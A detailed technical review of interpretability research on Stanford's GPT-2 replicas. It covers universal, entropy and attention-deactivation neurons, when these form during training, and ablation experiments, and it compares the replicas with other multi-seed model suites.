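Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun. Some labels come from the tokens themselves and others from spaCy, a program that marks grammatical properties. The test then measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

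1 − [(1 − β) × variance on "no" tokens + β × variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

Here β is the share of "yes" tokens. Suppose 1 percent of tokens are the word "on". A neuron's activation averages 4 on these tokens, with a variance of 1, and 0 on all others, with a variance of 0.01. The total variance is about 0.178, but the weighted average of the variances within the two groups is 0.020, so the label explains 89 percent of the variance.

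The most common family is single-word (unigram) neurons, which activate almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers. They often distinguish between uses of the same letters, so two neurons for "an" may respond differently to the word "an", the start of "anagram" and the middle of "gigantism". The token's starting vector already identifies it, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this vector is too small to hold all the useful information about the token, and that the neurons extend it.

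An alphabet neuron is a kind of single-word neuron that activates most strongly on one letter, such as "m", and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter. Arwen has universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one. One activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Gurnee and colleagues found many more by rerunning the single-word tests with all labels shifted by one position. These neurons are most common in the fifth to seventh layers. Neurons work on one position at a time, so an attention head must first bring over information about the previous token.

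Position neurons respond to a token's place in the text, whatever the token is. One might be active for the first 50 tokens and off afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues identified these neurons by the mutual information between activation and position, which measures how much you can learn about one from the other. They are concentrated in the first three layers. Elena Voita and colleagues had already found similar neurons in Meta's OPT models.

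Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties, such as negation, plurals or verb forms, and occur at all depths. Topic neurons respond to a subject or type of text. One activates most strongly on places in Canada, another on medical text, and several on any text that isn't in English. Topics are hard to label automatically. Gurnee and colleagues used the source of each text and the output of a topic model, but they say this leaves many interpretable neurons unclassified.

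Most of the published examples come from arwen, though 20 position neurons come from alias. All of them are universal, so similar neurons exist in the other four runs of the same size. The labels for what the neurons do are less certain than the matches between runs, because a neuron that responds to "on" may also respond to something rare that no test covers.

### Near-duplicate neurons

The near-duplicates of a universal neuron can be numerous. Arwen has 105 neurons that respond to the special token at the start of a text. This seems wasteful, because one neuron with larger output weights could replace several. Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations:

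- Weight decay may reward splitting the work. It penalises the square of each weight, so one output vector of length 2 costs 4, while two of length 1 cost 2 in total. The second neuron's input weights add to the cost, however.
- Dropout can reward spare parts, but in these models it applies to the output of the feed-forward layer and not to individual neurons.
- Some of the neurons may be left over from earlier in training.
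- The duplicates may agree on common inputs but each respond to different rare ones.
- The neurons may work as an ensemble, where each makes partly independent errors and the errors average out.

Very few of the neurons have nearly identical weights, which favours the last two explanations. Duplicates also complicate experiments, because if a researcher switches off one neuron and nothing changes, a near-duplicate may be doing the same job.

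### Neurons that promote or suppress groups of tokens

A neuron's output weights show what it does to the prediction. The matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for each token is called the unembedding matrix, **W**ᵤ, and the scores are called logits. If **w** is now a neuron's output vector, the product

**W**ᵤ**w**

contains one number per token, which estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit when it activates. The estimate leaves out the final normalisation and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

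Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens and barely affect the rest. One in arwen promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, such as all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two. One promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

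The variance, skew and kurtosis of these 50,257 numbers are enough to tell the patterns apart. Skew is positive if the longer tail is on the positive side and negative if it is on the other. For three idealised neurons, the values are:

| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises 500 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 98.5 |
| lowers 500 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.9 | 98.5 |
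| raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A kurtosis far above 3, the value for a normal distribution, indicates that a neuron targets a small group. The sign of the skew shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses that group, and variance distinguishes partition neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for every neuron in all five medium replicas, using cosine similarities so that vector length doesn't matter. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, then give way suddenly to suppression neurons at the very end. The curves are nearly the same in all five runs, which makes this the best-supported result about what neurons do in the replicas. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Those models use separate matrices for input and output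 tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from becoming too sure of it. Many neurons promote or suppress the same group, so the researchers propose that the model combines them as an ensemble to get a better-calibrated estimate.

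Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found the same order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network and peaked about 85 percent of the way through, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. But both types were five to eight times as common in Microsoft's Phi models as in GPT-2.

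Lad and colleagues also tested the ensemble idea. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token was "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat all those that used only one, and some beat the model's own accuracy. This is weak evidence for the ensemble idea, because a classifier with more inputs normally does better, and these classifiers had to answer only one yes-or-no question, while the model had to choose among all tokens.

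The pattern also appears in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), most of these models have their prediction and suppression neurons mainly in a final block that runs only once. Ouro also has them in the repeated block, so its early layers must start each new pass by undoing the move towards specific tokens.

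The method is less reliable for many newer models because their neurons have gates. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that such a neuron multiplies two values, one of which can be strongly negative. With a gate value of 3, the activation is about 5.7 for an input value of 2 and about −5.7 for an input value of −2. The same neuron can therefore promote years in one context and suppress them in another, and its output weights alone don't show which it is doing. GPT-2's neurons have no gates and their activations never fall much below zero, so the replicas don't have this problem.

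Gerstner and Schütze also compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 gated models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect in the residual stream, while those in the last layers tend to weaken it. This pattern does not explain why the replicas' neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights are mostly in early layers.

### Entropy neurons

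Because of weight decay, Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons with very large weights to be important. Most of those they found in arwen respond to the start of the text. The 15th largest, L23.945, was more interesting. It is neuron 945 in the last layer (layers are numbered from 0). Its effect on the logits has the lowest variance of any neuron in the model, so it hardly favours any token over another. It also has no later layers to act through.

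The only remaining step before the unembedding is the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream **x**:

LayerNorm(**x**) = (**x** − mean of **x**) / standard deviation of **x**

The neuron can make the model less certain in the following way:

1. It adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores.
2. This increases the standard deviation of the stream.
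3. The normalisation divides the whole stream by the larger number, including the part that determines the logits.
4. All the logits move closer together, and the softmax gives more even probabilities.

Suppose that three candidate words have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The residual stream in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers, and if their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, the vector's length is 32. The neuron adds a vector of length 55 at right angles to it. The new length is √(32² + 55²), or about 64, so the standard deviation doubles and the logits halve:

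| | First word | Second word | Third word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| Logits 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It almost doubles here, but the ranking of the words by probability stays the same. Raising the temperature when generating text has the same effect.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at larger and larger values. This increased both the entropy and the divisor in the normalisation much more than doing the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

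L22.2882, in the layer before, has an output vector that points almost opposite to L23.945's, with a cosine similarity of −0.886, and activating it lowers the entropy rather than raising it. Adding a vector can shorten the stream only if it cancels part of what is already there, so the stream must usually have a component in the direction of L23.945's output.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that fixing an activation at an artificial value doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. These cases may arise when the stream points away from the neuron's output direction, because a moderate activation then shortens the stream.

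The experiments cover only arwen and alias, whose pair of opposed neurons is even more pronounced than arwen's. Checking the other eight replicas would take little compute, because the weights alone are enough to find candidate neurons.

### Later work on entropy neurons

In *VISIT* (2023), Katz and Belinkov had already noticed neurons with very large weights and a nearly uniform effect on the vocabulary. They called them regularization neurons and guessed that they add a constant bias to the residual stream.

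In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss with and without holding the divisor in the final normalisation constant. Holding it constant made little difference for random neurons but made the change much smaller for six entropy neurons, so most of those six neurons' effect passes through the normalisation.

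They also found that the direct effect is so small because the entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. About a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions are shrunk this way.

Other models have entropy neurons too. The normalisation accounts for about 80 percent of their effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is one reason for the difference. When they compared two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The replicas were also trained with dropout, so their entropy neurons are probably closer to those in OpenAI's GPT-2 than to Pythia's.

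On ordinary text, the neurons act as a hedge against confident mistakes. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. This result addresses the first of Gurnee and colleagues' caveats, though in a different model.

The neuron's hedging is clearest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages so that induction heads could predict the second occurrence by copying the first. Limiting neuron 2378 to its average activation from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent. In naturally repeated text, the reduction was up to 20 percent. The neuron's activation on the second occurrence averaged about 9. It fell to about 4 when they disabled the main induction head, but only to about 8 when they replaced that head's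 output with its average during repetition. So the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, and much less to which token comes next.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence by shifting each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. In GPT-2 small, these neurons matter less than the entropy neurons.

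*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct confirmation. They replaced the varying divisor in every normalisation layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 models with a constant and briefly trained the models to adapt. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but made no difference in the altered model. Ordinary additional training also weakened the neurons, but did not disable them completely. The altered model was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this.

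Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, revised the definition of entropy neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write in the ignored directions have smaller weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable criterion. They also tested whether entropy neurons stop models from copying false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy". When they ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, 2.5 percent of the answers that had been neither false nor memorised changed to the false one, compared with 0.3 percent when they ablated random neurons. Only 0.4 percent of the memorised answers changed to the false one, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. The effect is real but small, so these neurons aren't the main reason why a model trusts its memory over the text.

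Stolfo and colleagues tested the link with induction heads only on exact repetitions. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes this limitation and applies the idea to models that answer questions from retrieved documents, where it is useful to know how certain an answer is.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) interprets four of the same neurons in GPT-2 small differently. In his account, neurons 2123 and 2910 push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", while 584 and 2378 suppress wrong candidates. I find the entropy explanation more convincing. Balogh reports that a group of five neurons, including 2123 and 2910, produces 54 percent of the measured output by length, yet removing it raises perplexity by only 0.2 percent. He suggests that the residual stream overwrites their contribution, but there is no later layer that could do this. A large output in directions that the unembedding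 ignores would explain both figures.

### Attention-deactivation neurons

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so it must always attend to something. When a head has nothing useful to do, it often puts nearly all its attention on the special token at the start of the text. No token comes before this one, so a head gets the same output from it in every text. In the median head in arwen, this output is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends almost entirely to the first token produces little output.

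For example, suppose the first token's output has length 0.05, and the outputs from all the other tokens have length 1 and point in the same direction. If the first token receives 20 percent of the attention, the head's output has length at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81. If the first token receives 90 percent, the length is at most 0.145.

A neuron in an earlier layer can cause this shift by making the current token's query more similar to the first token's key, which raises the first token's attention score. An increase of 3 in the scaled score multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20, which raises the first token's share of attention from 50 to 95 percent.

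Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that activate or deactivate attention heads by passing each neuron's output through a head's query weights and calculating how strongly the result aligns with the first token's key. A positive result suggests that the neuron deactivates the head, and a negative one suggests that it activates the head. Results from different layers of a replica are not directly comparable, because the calculation leaves out Stanford's division of attention scores by layer number. In a replica's sixth layer, the raw attention score has to rise by 144 to increase the scaled score by 3, compared with 24 in OpenAI's GPT-2.

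They then tested the best candidates by removing each neuron's contribution from the input of one head. When they removed the output of L4.3594, head 0 in the next layer attended less to the first token and produced a larger output. They show five more neurons that activate or deactivate heads. All the examples come from arwen, and no one appears to have looked for their counterparts in other replicas.

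Later work supports the idea that attention to the first token can switch a head off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task where the head should act only after a certain trigger. It proves that a one-layer model can make its error vanish on this task only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token everywhere else. This isn't necessary when the attention weights don't have to sum to one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing single heads that attend mostly to the first token had little effect on general-knowledge test scores in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

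But a head that attends to the first token can still be active. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes small models in which the favoured token has an output of normal size, and the head uses it to send the same information to every position. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares several ways to find inactive heads and reports that they identify different heads. It is therefore safer to measure the size of a head's output as well, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

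In GPT-2, much of the attention to the first token doesn't depend on the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to the constant that each head adds to its queries. This constant matches a signal that the first feed-forward layer writes at the first position. Moving the signal to another position moved the attention there too. So deactivation neurons probably adjust an existing default.

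At least for induction heads, the influence of neurons is spread over hundreds of them rather than concentrated in a small group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect to five induction heads. Replacing the activations of the top 100 with their averages removed less than 1 percent of the model's advantage on repeated text. Replacing the top 1,000 removed 19.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons.

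## When do the recurring neurons form, and does the model depend on them?

Most of the universal neurons in the small replicas already exist a quarter of the way through training. Nobody seems to have counted them at an earlier checkpoint, so it is unknown when they first form. Switching off the universal neurons changes the model's predictions considerably. The same experiment suggested that the other 95 percent of neurons hardly matter, which is difficult to reconcile with other research on GPT-2.

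### Universal neurons at three checkpoints

Nandan and colleagues combined the seeds with the checkpoints. They took the five small replicas at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, ran 5 million tokens of text through each, and calculated the excess correlation of alias's neurons with each of the other four runs in turn. On average, these shares of neurons were universal:

| Training step | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
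|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, that is about 1,750, 2,050 and 2,100 neurons. Nandan and colleagues describe the growth as steady, but about 85 percent of it happened between the first two checkpoints. They also conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but by the first checkpoint, at step 100,000, a replica has already processed 52 billion tokens and gone through OpenWebText almost six times. The table can't show whether the share reached 4.74 percent at step 2,000 or at step 90,000.

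The table also can't show what happens in the last quarter of training. Gurnee and colleagues found 4.16 percent in the finished alias model, which is lower than the table's share at step 300,000. However, they averaged over four runs, which is probably stricter than scoring each pair separately, so the difference may come from the method. Only a count at step 400,000 with the same method would show whether the share declines.

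### Do the same neurons stay universal?

Nandan and colleagues also calculated persistence, the share of universal neurons at one checkpoint that are still universal at a later one. It was over 80 percent overall, highest in the last two layers (10 and 11, counting from 0) at over 90 percent, and lowest in layers 2 to 5. If the universal neurons were a random set at each checkpoint, persistence would be about 6 percent, so the high persistence is strong evidence that universality is a lasting property of particular neurons.

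The set of universal neurons changes somewhat, even though its size stays nearly constant. If 85 percent of the universal neurons at step 200,000 were still universal at step 300,000, about one in six of those at step 300,000 would be new.

Nandan and colleagues attribute the losses to gradual drift in the model's representations, but some of the losses may be noise. At step 300,000, 58 percent of the universal neurons score between 0.5 and 0.6, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a loss. A neuron can also stop counting as universal because its counterpart in the other run changed.

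Persistence was higher between steps 200,000 and 300,000 than in the previous 100,000 steps, which Nandan and colleagues interpret as stabilisation. But the learning rate was on average 40 percent lower in the later interval, so smaller updates alone may explain why the neurons changed less.

A neuron can also remain universal while its function changes. Xu and colleagues describe such a change in a sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia. At the start of training, the feature responded to "firm" in any sense, including a firm threat. By the end, it responded mainly to companies.

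Other studies have found much more turnover. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each, Wilam identified the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to it. These sets were still changing after two trillion tokens, although the model's loss on the most predictable parts of the code had stopped falling after 84 billion. In a typical set, only 14 percent of the neurons present at 84 billion tokens were still there at the end. Many neurons that left a set later returned, so membership seems to rotate within a larger pool. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 study of circuits, in which the mechanisms stayed consistent but the participating neurons fluctuated considerably.

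Wilam argues that this doesn't contradict the high persistence in the replicas, because the two studies followed different kinds of neurons. A universal neuron is specialised enough to have a close counterpart in another run, while most of the 7,373 neurons in each of Wilam's sets are probably much less specialised. Wilam also cites Yao and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia, where the number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then remained involved. A model may therefore have a stable core of specialised neurons among many others that keep changing roles.

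### What forms before step 100,000

Other parts of language models form with much less training than a replica has had by step 100,000. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads appear after 64 million to 3 billion tokens, which would be between steps 120 and 5,700 in a replica. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads appear at about step 1,000 in Pythia, and that function-vector heads, which extract the task from examples in a prompt, appear around step 16,000. A replica would have processed the same amount of text by steps 4,000 and 64,000. If the number of updates matters more than the amount of text, as the behavioural phases suggest, the heads would appear earlier.

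Universal neurons probably don't all form at once. Previous-token neurons can't work until an attention head supplies their input, but single-word neurons don't need one. Among the autoencoder features that Xu and colleagues tracked, those for single tokens also appeared before those for groups of related words. Single-word neurons may therefore become universal before topic neurons do.

Research on individual attention heads in the replicas has made little use of the checkpoints. An exception is *Successor Heads* (2023), which examines heads that raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". It tracks the strongest such head through the training of celebrimbor and several Pythia models, and shows the resulting curve but doesn't date the head's emergence. The researchers also found features in celebrimbor that represent the last digit of a number,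 which they had first identified in Pythia-1.4B. Because they studied only one replica, they couldn't test whether successor heads form at the same time in different seeds.

### How to date the neurons

Each run has 308 checkpoints before step 100,000, which is enough to find out when universal neurons form. Repeating Nandan and colleagues' count at earlier steps would only show when a neuron has formed in the slower of the runs being compared. For example, if a neuron forms at step 1,000 in one run and its counterpart forms at step 3,000 in another, the two won't match until step 3,000.

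Comparing early checkpoints with finished models avoids this problem:

1. Find the universal neurons at step 400,000 and their counterparts in the other four runs.
2. Run the same text through an earlier checkpoint of the first run and the final checkpoints of the others. Calculate each neuron's excess correlation with its final counterparts.
3. Date the neuron to the first checkpoint at which this score reaches half its final value and stays above it.
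4. Search the early checkpoint for any other neuron that matches the counterparts better. If there is one, the function may have moved from one neuron to another.

A neuron keeps its number throughout a run, so step 2 needs no search. The untrained model at step 0 would provide a baseline. Battlestar would be a better reference than alias, whose activations collapsed early in training.

Wilam's study suggests two more precautions. Wilam measured every set of neurons with two versions of the test prompts, which showed how much of the apparent change was noise. A study of the replicas would also need to measure neurons on two samples of text. Wilam also found that twelve Python elements seemed to settle near the end of training only because the last checkpoints were closer to their comparison points. The replicas' checkpoints are 10 steps apart at first and 1,000 steps apart later, so a study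 of how fast neurons change has to compare checkpoints that are the same number of steps apart.

Forty checkpoints from each of the five small runs, spaced closely at the start and more widely later, would be enough for a first answer. Their weights take up only about 52 gigabytes.

### What happens when the neurons are switched off

To test whether the model depends on universal neurons, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. Their main measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in a text, it is

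KL = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is a token's probability in the original model and *q* its probability after the ablation. Identical predictions give a KL divergence of zero. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and the altered model gives each 50 percent, the result is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19.

Nandan and colleagues also measured the loss, because KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed but not whether they got worse. Ablating all universal neurons substantially increased both the KL divergence and the loss, while ablating all non-universal neurons had little effect at any of the three checkpoints. The researchers concluded that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

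They also ablated universal neurons one layer at a time, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This may have more to do with the layer than with universality. Lad and colleagues found that removing the whole first layer was catastrophic in GPT-2 and Pythia models, while removing a middle layer did little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that the first layer was the only one whose removal did serious damage.

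One reason is that GPT-2's first feed-forward layer effectively completes the representation of each token. *Copy Suppression* subtracted the token's starting vector from the residual stream just after this layer, and the loss of GPT-2 small barely changed, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers can therefore get the information they need about the token from the first layer's output.

### Can a model do without 95 percent of its neurons?

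At step 300,000, about 34,760 of the 36,864 neurons are non-universal. Zeroing all of them would leave an average of 175 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer. This would remove as many neurons as deleting more than 11 of the 12 feed-forward layers.

Much smaller ablations do measurable damage. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), removing only the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small raised perplexity by 10 percent on one group of tokens and 43 percent on another. *No Free Swap* (2026) gives results for whole layers of GPT-2 medium, including their attention heads:

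| Layers removed | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 of 24 | 5.1 to 6.5% |
| 2 of 24 | 11.8% |
| 3 of 24 | 22.3% |

The damage grows faster than the number of layers, because each removal also disturbs the input to the layers that remain.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 can work without many of its parts, but none of it involves removing close to 95 percent of the neurons. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found that about half the layers of a Mamba model could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and reported similar robustness in GPT-2 small. But this was on one narrow task, and at each step the researchers chose the layer whose removal did the least harm. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced five of GPT-2 medium's middle feed-forward layers with linear maps, and the model performed as well as before. Those maps still did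 part of the layers' work, and the researchers briefly trained the model further after each replacement.

Setting neurons to zero, rather than to their average activation, does not explain the result either. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) points out that zeroing can exaggerate the importance of a part that mainly adds a constant, because the rest of the model relies on that constant. But universal neurons are off most of the time, so zeroing them usually changes little, and the neurons that are almost always on are mostly non-universal. Zeroing should therefore make the non-universal neurons look more important.

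A likelier explanation is that the experiment ablated far fewer neurons than its description suggests. Nandan and colleagues don't state how many they switched off, and they call the non-universal ones "control" neurons, which could mean they ablated only a sample of them. Their code might also contain a mistake. It is unclear how they chose the neurons in four of the five models, since their method uses only alias as the reference run but their ablation results cover all five.

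The effect of ablating the universal neurons is more believable, because they have unusually large weights and ablating all of them at once removes many near-duplicates that could otherwise compensate for each other. But without ablating a random set of the same size for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to universal neurons.

Wilam did make this comparison in OpenCoder, for the 16 Python elements with suitable test positions. At the end of training, removing an element's own set of neurons typically increased the loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. Yet for 8 of the 16 elements, removing at least one of 320 random sets increased the loss by as much as removing the element's own set.

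The same test would work in the replicas. For every universal neuron, researchers could ablate a non-universal one from the same layer with similar weights and a similar activation frequency, and repeat this with many different selections. They could then ablate more non-universal neurons, going from 5 to 95 percent of the model's neurons, and record the loss at each stage. If Nandan and colleagues' result is correct, the loss should stay almost flat throughout.

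## What can the replicas show that OpenAI's GPT-2 cannot, and where do newer suites do better?

The replicas can show how often a part of GPT-2 reappears when the model is trained with a new seed, when that part forms, and how it relates to the text the model was trained on. OpenAI's GPT-2 can't show any of this, because OpenAI released only one finished model per size and kept that text private. But five runs are too few to reveal rare outcomes, and newer suites offer more runs, more sizes or better control over what the seed changes.

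### The replicas and OpenAI's GPT-2 compared

| | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Stanford replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | four, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | two, 124 and 355 million parameters |
| Runs per size | 1 | 5 |
| Checkpoints per run | final model only | about 609 |
| Training text | WebText, unpublished | OpenWebText, public |
| Training logs | none | public, including failed runs |
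| Attention scores | standard | divided by the layer number |
| Published circuits and autoencoders | many | few |

The replicas' training text is public, so a researcher can count how often a replica was trained on a phrase, as Michaelov and colleagues did for their n-gram statistics. For OpenAI's GPT-2, counts from OpenWebText are only an estimate.

The last row of the table is the main reason researchers still start with OpenAI's weights. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the circuit that OpenAI's GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about two people, such as the one about Anna and Paul. The paper lists the circuit's heads by layer and number. That list is useless in a replica because, as Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, even when two models share the same architecture and data.

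The tests that identified the heads do carry over to the replicas. To check for induction heads, for example, *Interpretability in the Wild* ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and scored each head's attention pattern. This test works unchanged on a replica because the tokenizer is the same.

Autoencoders trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 don't work on the replicas, so each replica needs its own. An autoencoder stores each feature as a direction in one model's activations, and nothing makes another training run use the same direction for that feature. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 (1/√768) in magnitude. An autoencoder trained on OpenAI's model would therefore find little that makes sense in battlestar, one of the small replicas.

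### Is a head in OpenAI's GPT-2 typical?

Suppose a researcher finds a head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small that helps complete the sentences about two people. At the end of the sentence, it attends to the name that should come next and raises that name's probability. The researcher could use the five small replicas to find out whether such a head is typical:

1. Define the head by what it does, and fix the cut-offs in advance. Its attention pattern is not enough, so *Interpretability in the Wild* also measured how strongly a head's output points towards the name in question.
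2. Check that each replica completes the sentences correctly. If a run can't do the task, the absence of the head says little about how other runs do it.
3. Score all 144 heads in each run, whatever their layer.
4. Switch off the heads that pass, both one at a time and together. OpenAI's model has backup heads that take over when the main ones are disabled, so removing a single head may change little.
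5. Repeat the scoring at earlier checkpoints to see when the heads appear.

Trott measured attention to the previous token in two ways, as a plain average and relative to a token's attention to itself. The two measures gave the same results for when previous-token heads develop but different results for which layers they are in, so conclusions about a head's layer need more care than conclusions about its timing.

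The researcher would calculate a neuron's excess correlation with each replica. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 4 percent of alias's neurons pass the usual threshold, so finding no counterpart is normal, and finding one is much more informative.

If all five replicas have the head, it forms despite new seeds and Stanford's different data, settings and attention formula. If none has it, any of these differences could be the reason. To help narrow this down, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* offers the weights of ten models with the GPT-2 small design, five trained with Adam and five with AdamW. These models apparently compute attention without Stanford's division by layer number. If the head appears in them but in none of the replicas, that division is a plausible explanation.

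If these models also lack the head, they may have trained for too short a time, since each saw only 9 billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Curt Tigges and colleagues, which found that heads that copy names emerge in Pythia after 2 to 10 billion tokens.

A head's importance in OpenAI's model is not evidence that other training runs would produce a similar head. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found that, in later layers, the heads whose removal harmed the model most tended to be slightly less stable across seeds, although the correlations were small and noisy.

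### What five runs can establish

If a share *p* of all possible runs would develop the head, the probability that none of five runs has it is

(1 − *p*)⁵.

For a head that develops in one run out of five, this is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The researcher would have a one-in-three chance of missing it completely. More runs reduce the risk:

| Share of runs that develop the head | Missing from all 5 runs | Missing from all 10 runs | Missing from all 25 runs |
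|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 60% | 28% |

Finding the head in all five replicas is good evidence that most runs develop it, but not that nearly all do. If only 55 percent of runs developed the head, all five replicas would still have it 5 percent of the time. Likewise, if none of the five has it, up to 45 percent of runs could still develop it. Finding it in three of the five is compatible with any share from about 15 to 95 percent.

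OpenAI's own model doesn't count as a sixth sample, because the researcher chose the head after finding it in that model. In the medium size, leaving out arwen leaves four runs, and the chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in five rises to 41 percent.

### Other suites with several seeds or checkpoints

MultiBERTs, the 2021 release for BERT, has the most runs, with 25 finished models. But BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts each word from only the text before it, so the two are unlikely to contain the same circuits.

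Pythia, which EleutherAI released in 2023, covers the widest range of sizes. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-70m* page, the eight main sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. Each size has two models, one trained on the Pile and one on a version without duplicate documents. PolyPythias adds more seeds for the smaller sizes.

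Michaelov and colleagues call their own models Parc, short for "parallel architecture". Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models with the same seed train on the same sequences at the same steps, so differences between them can't come from the text. But each run is only 1 percent as long as a replica's.

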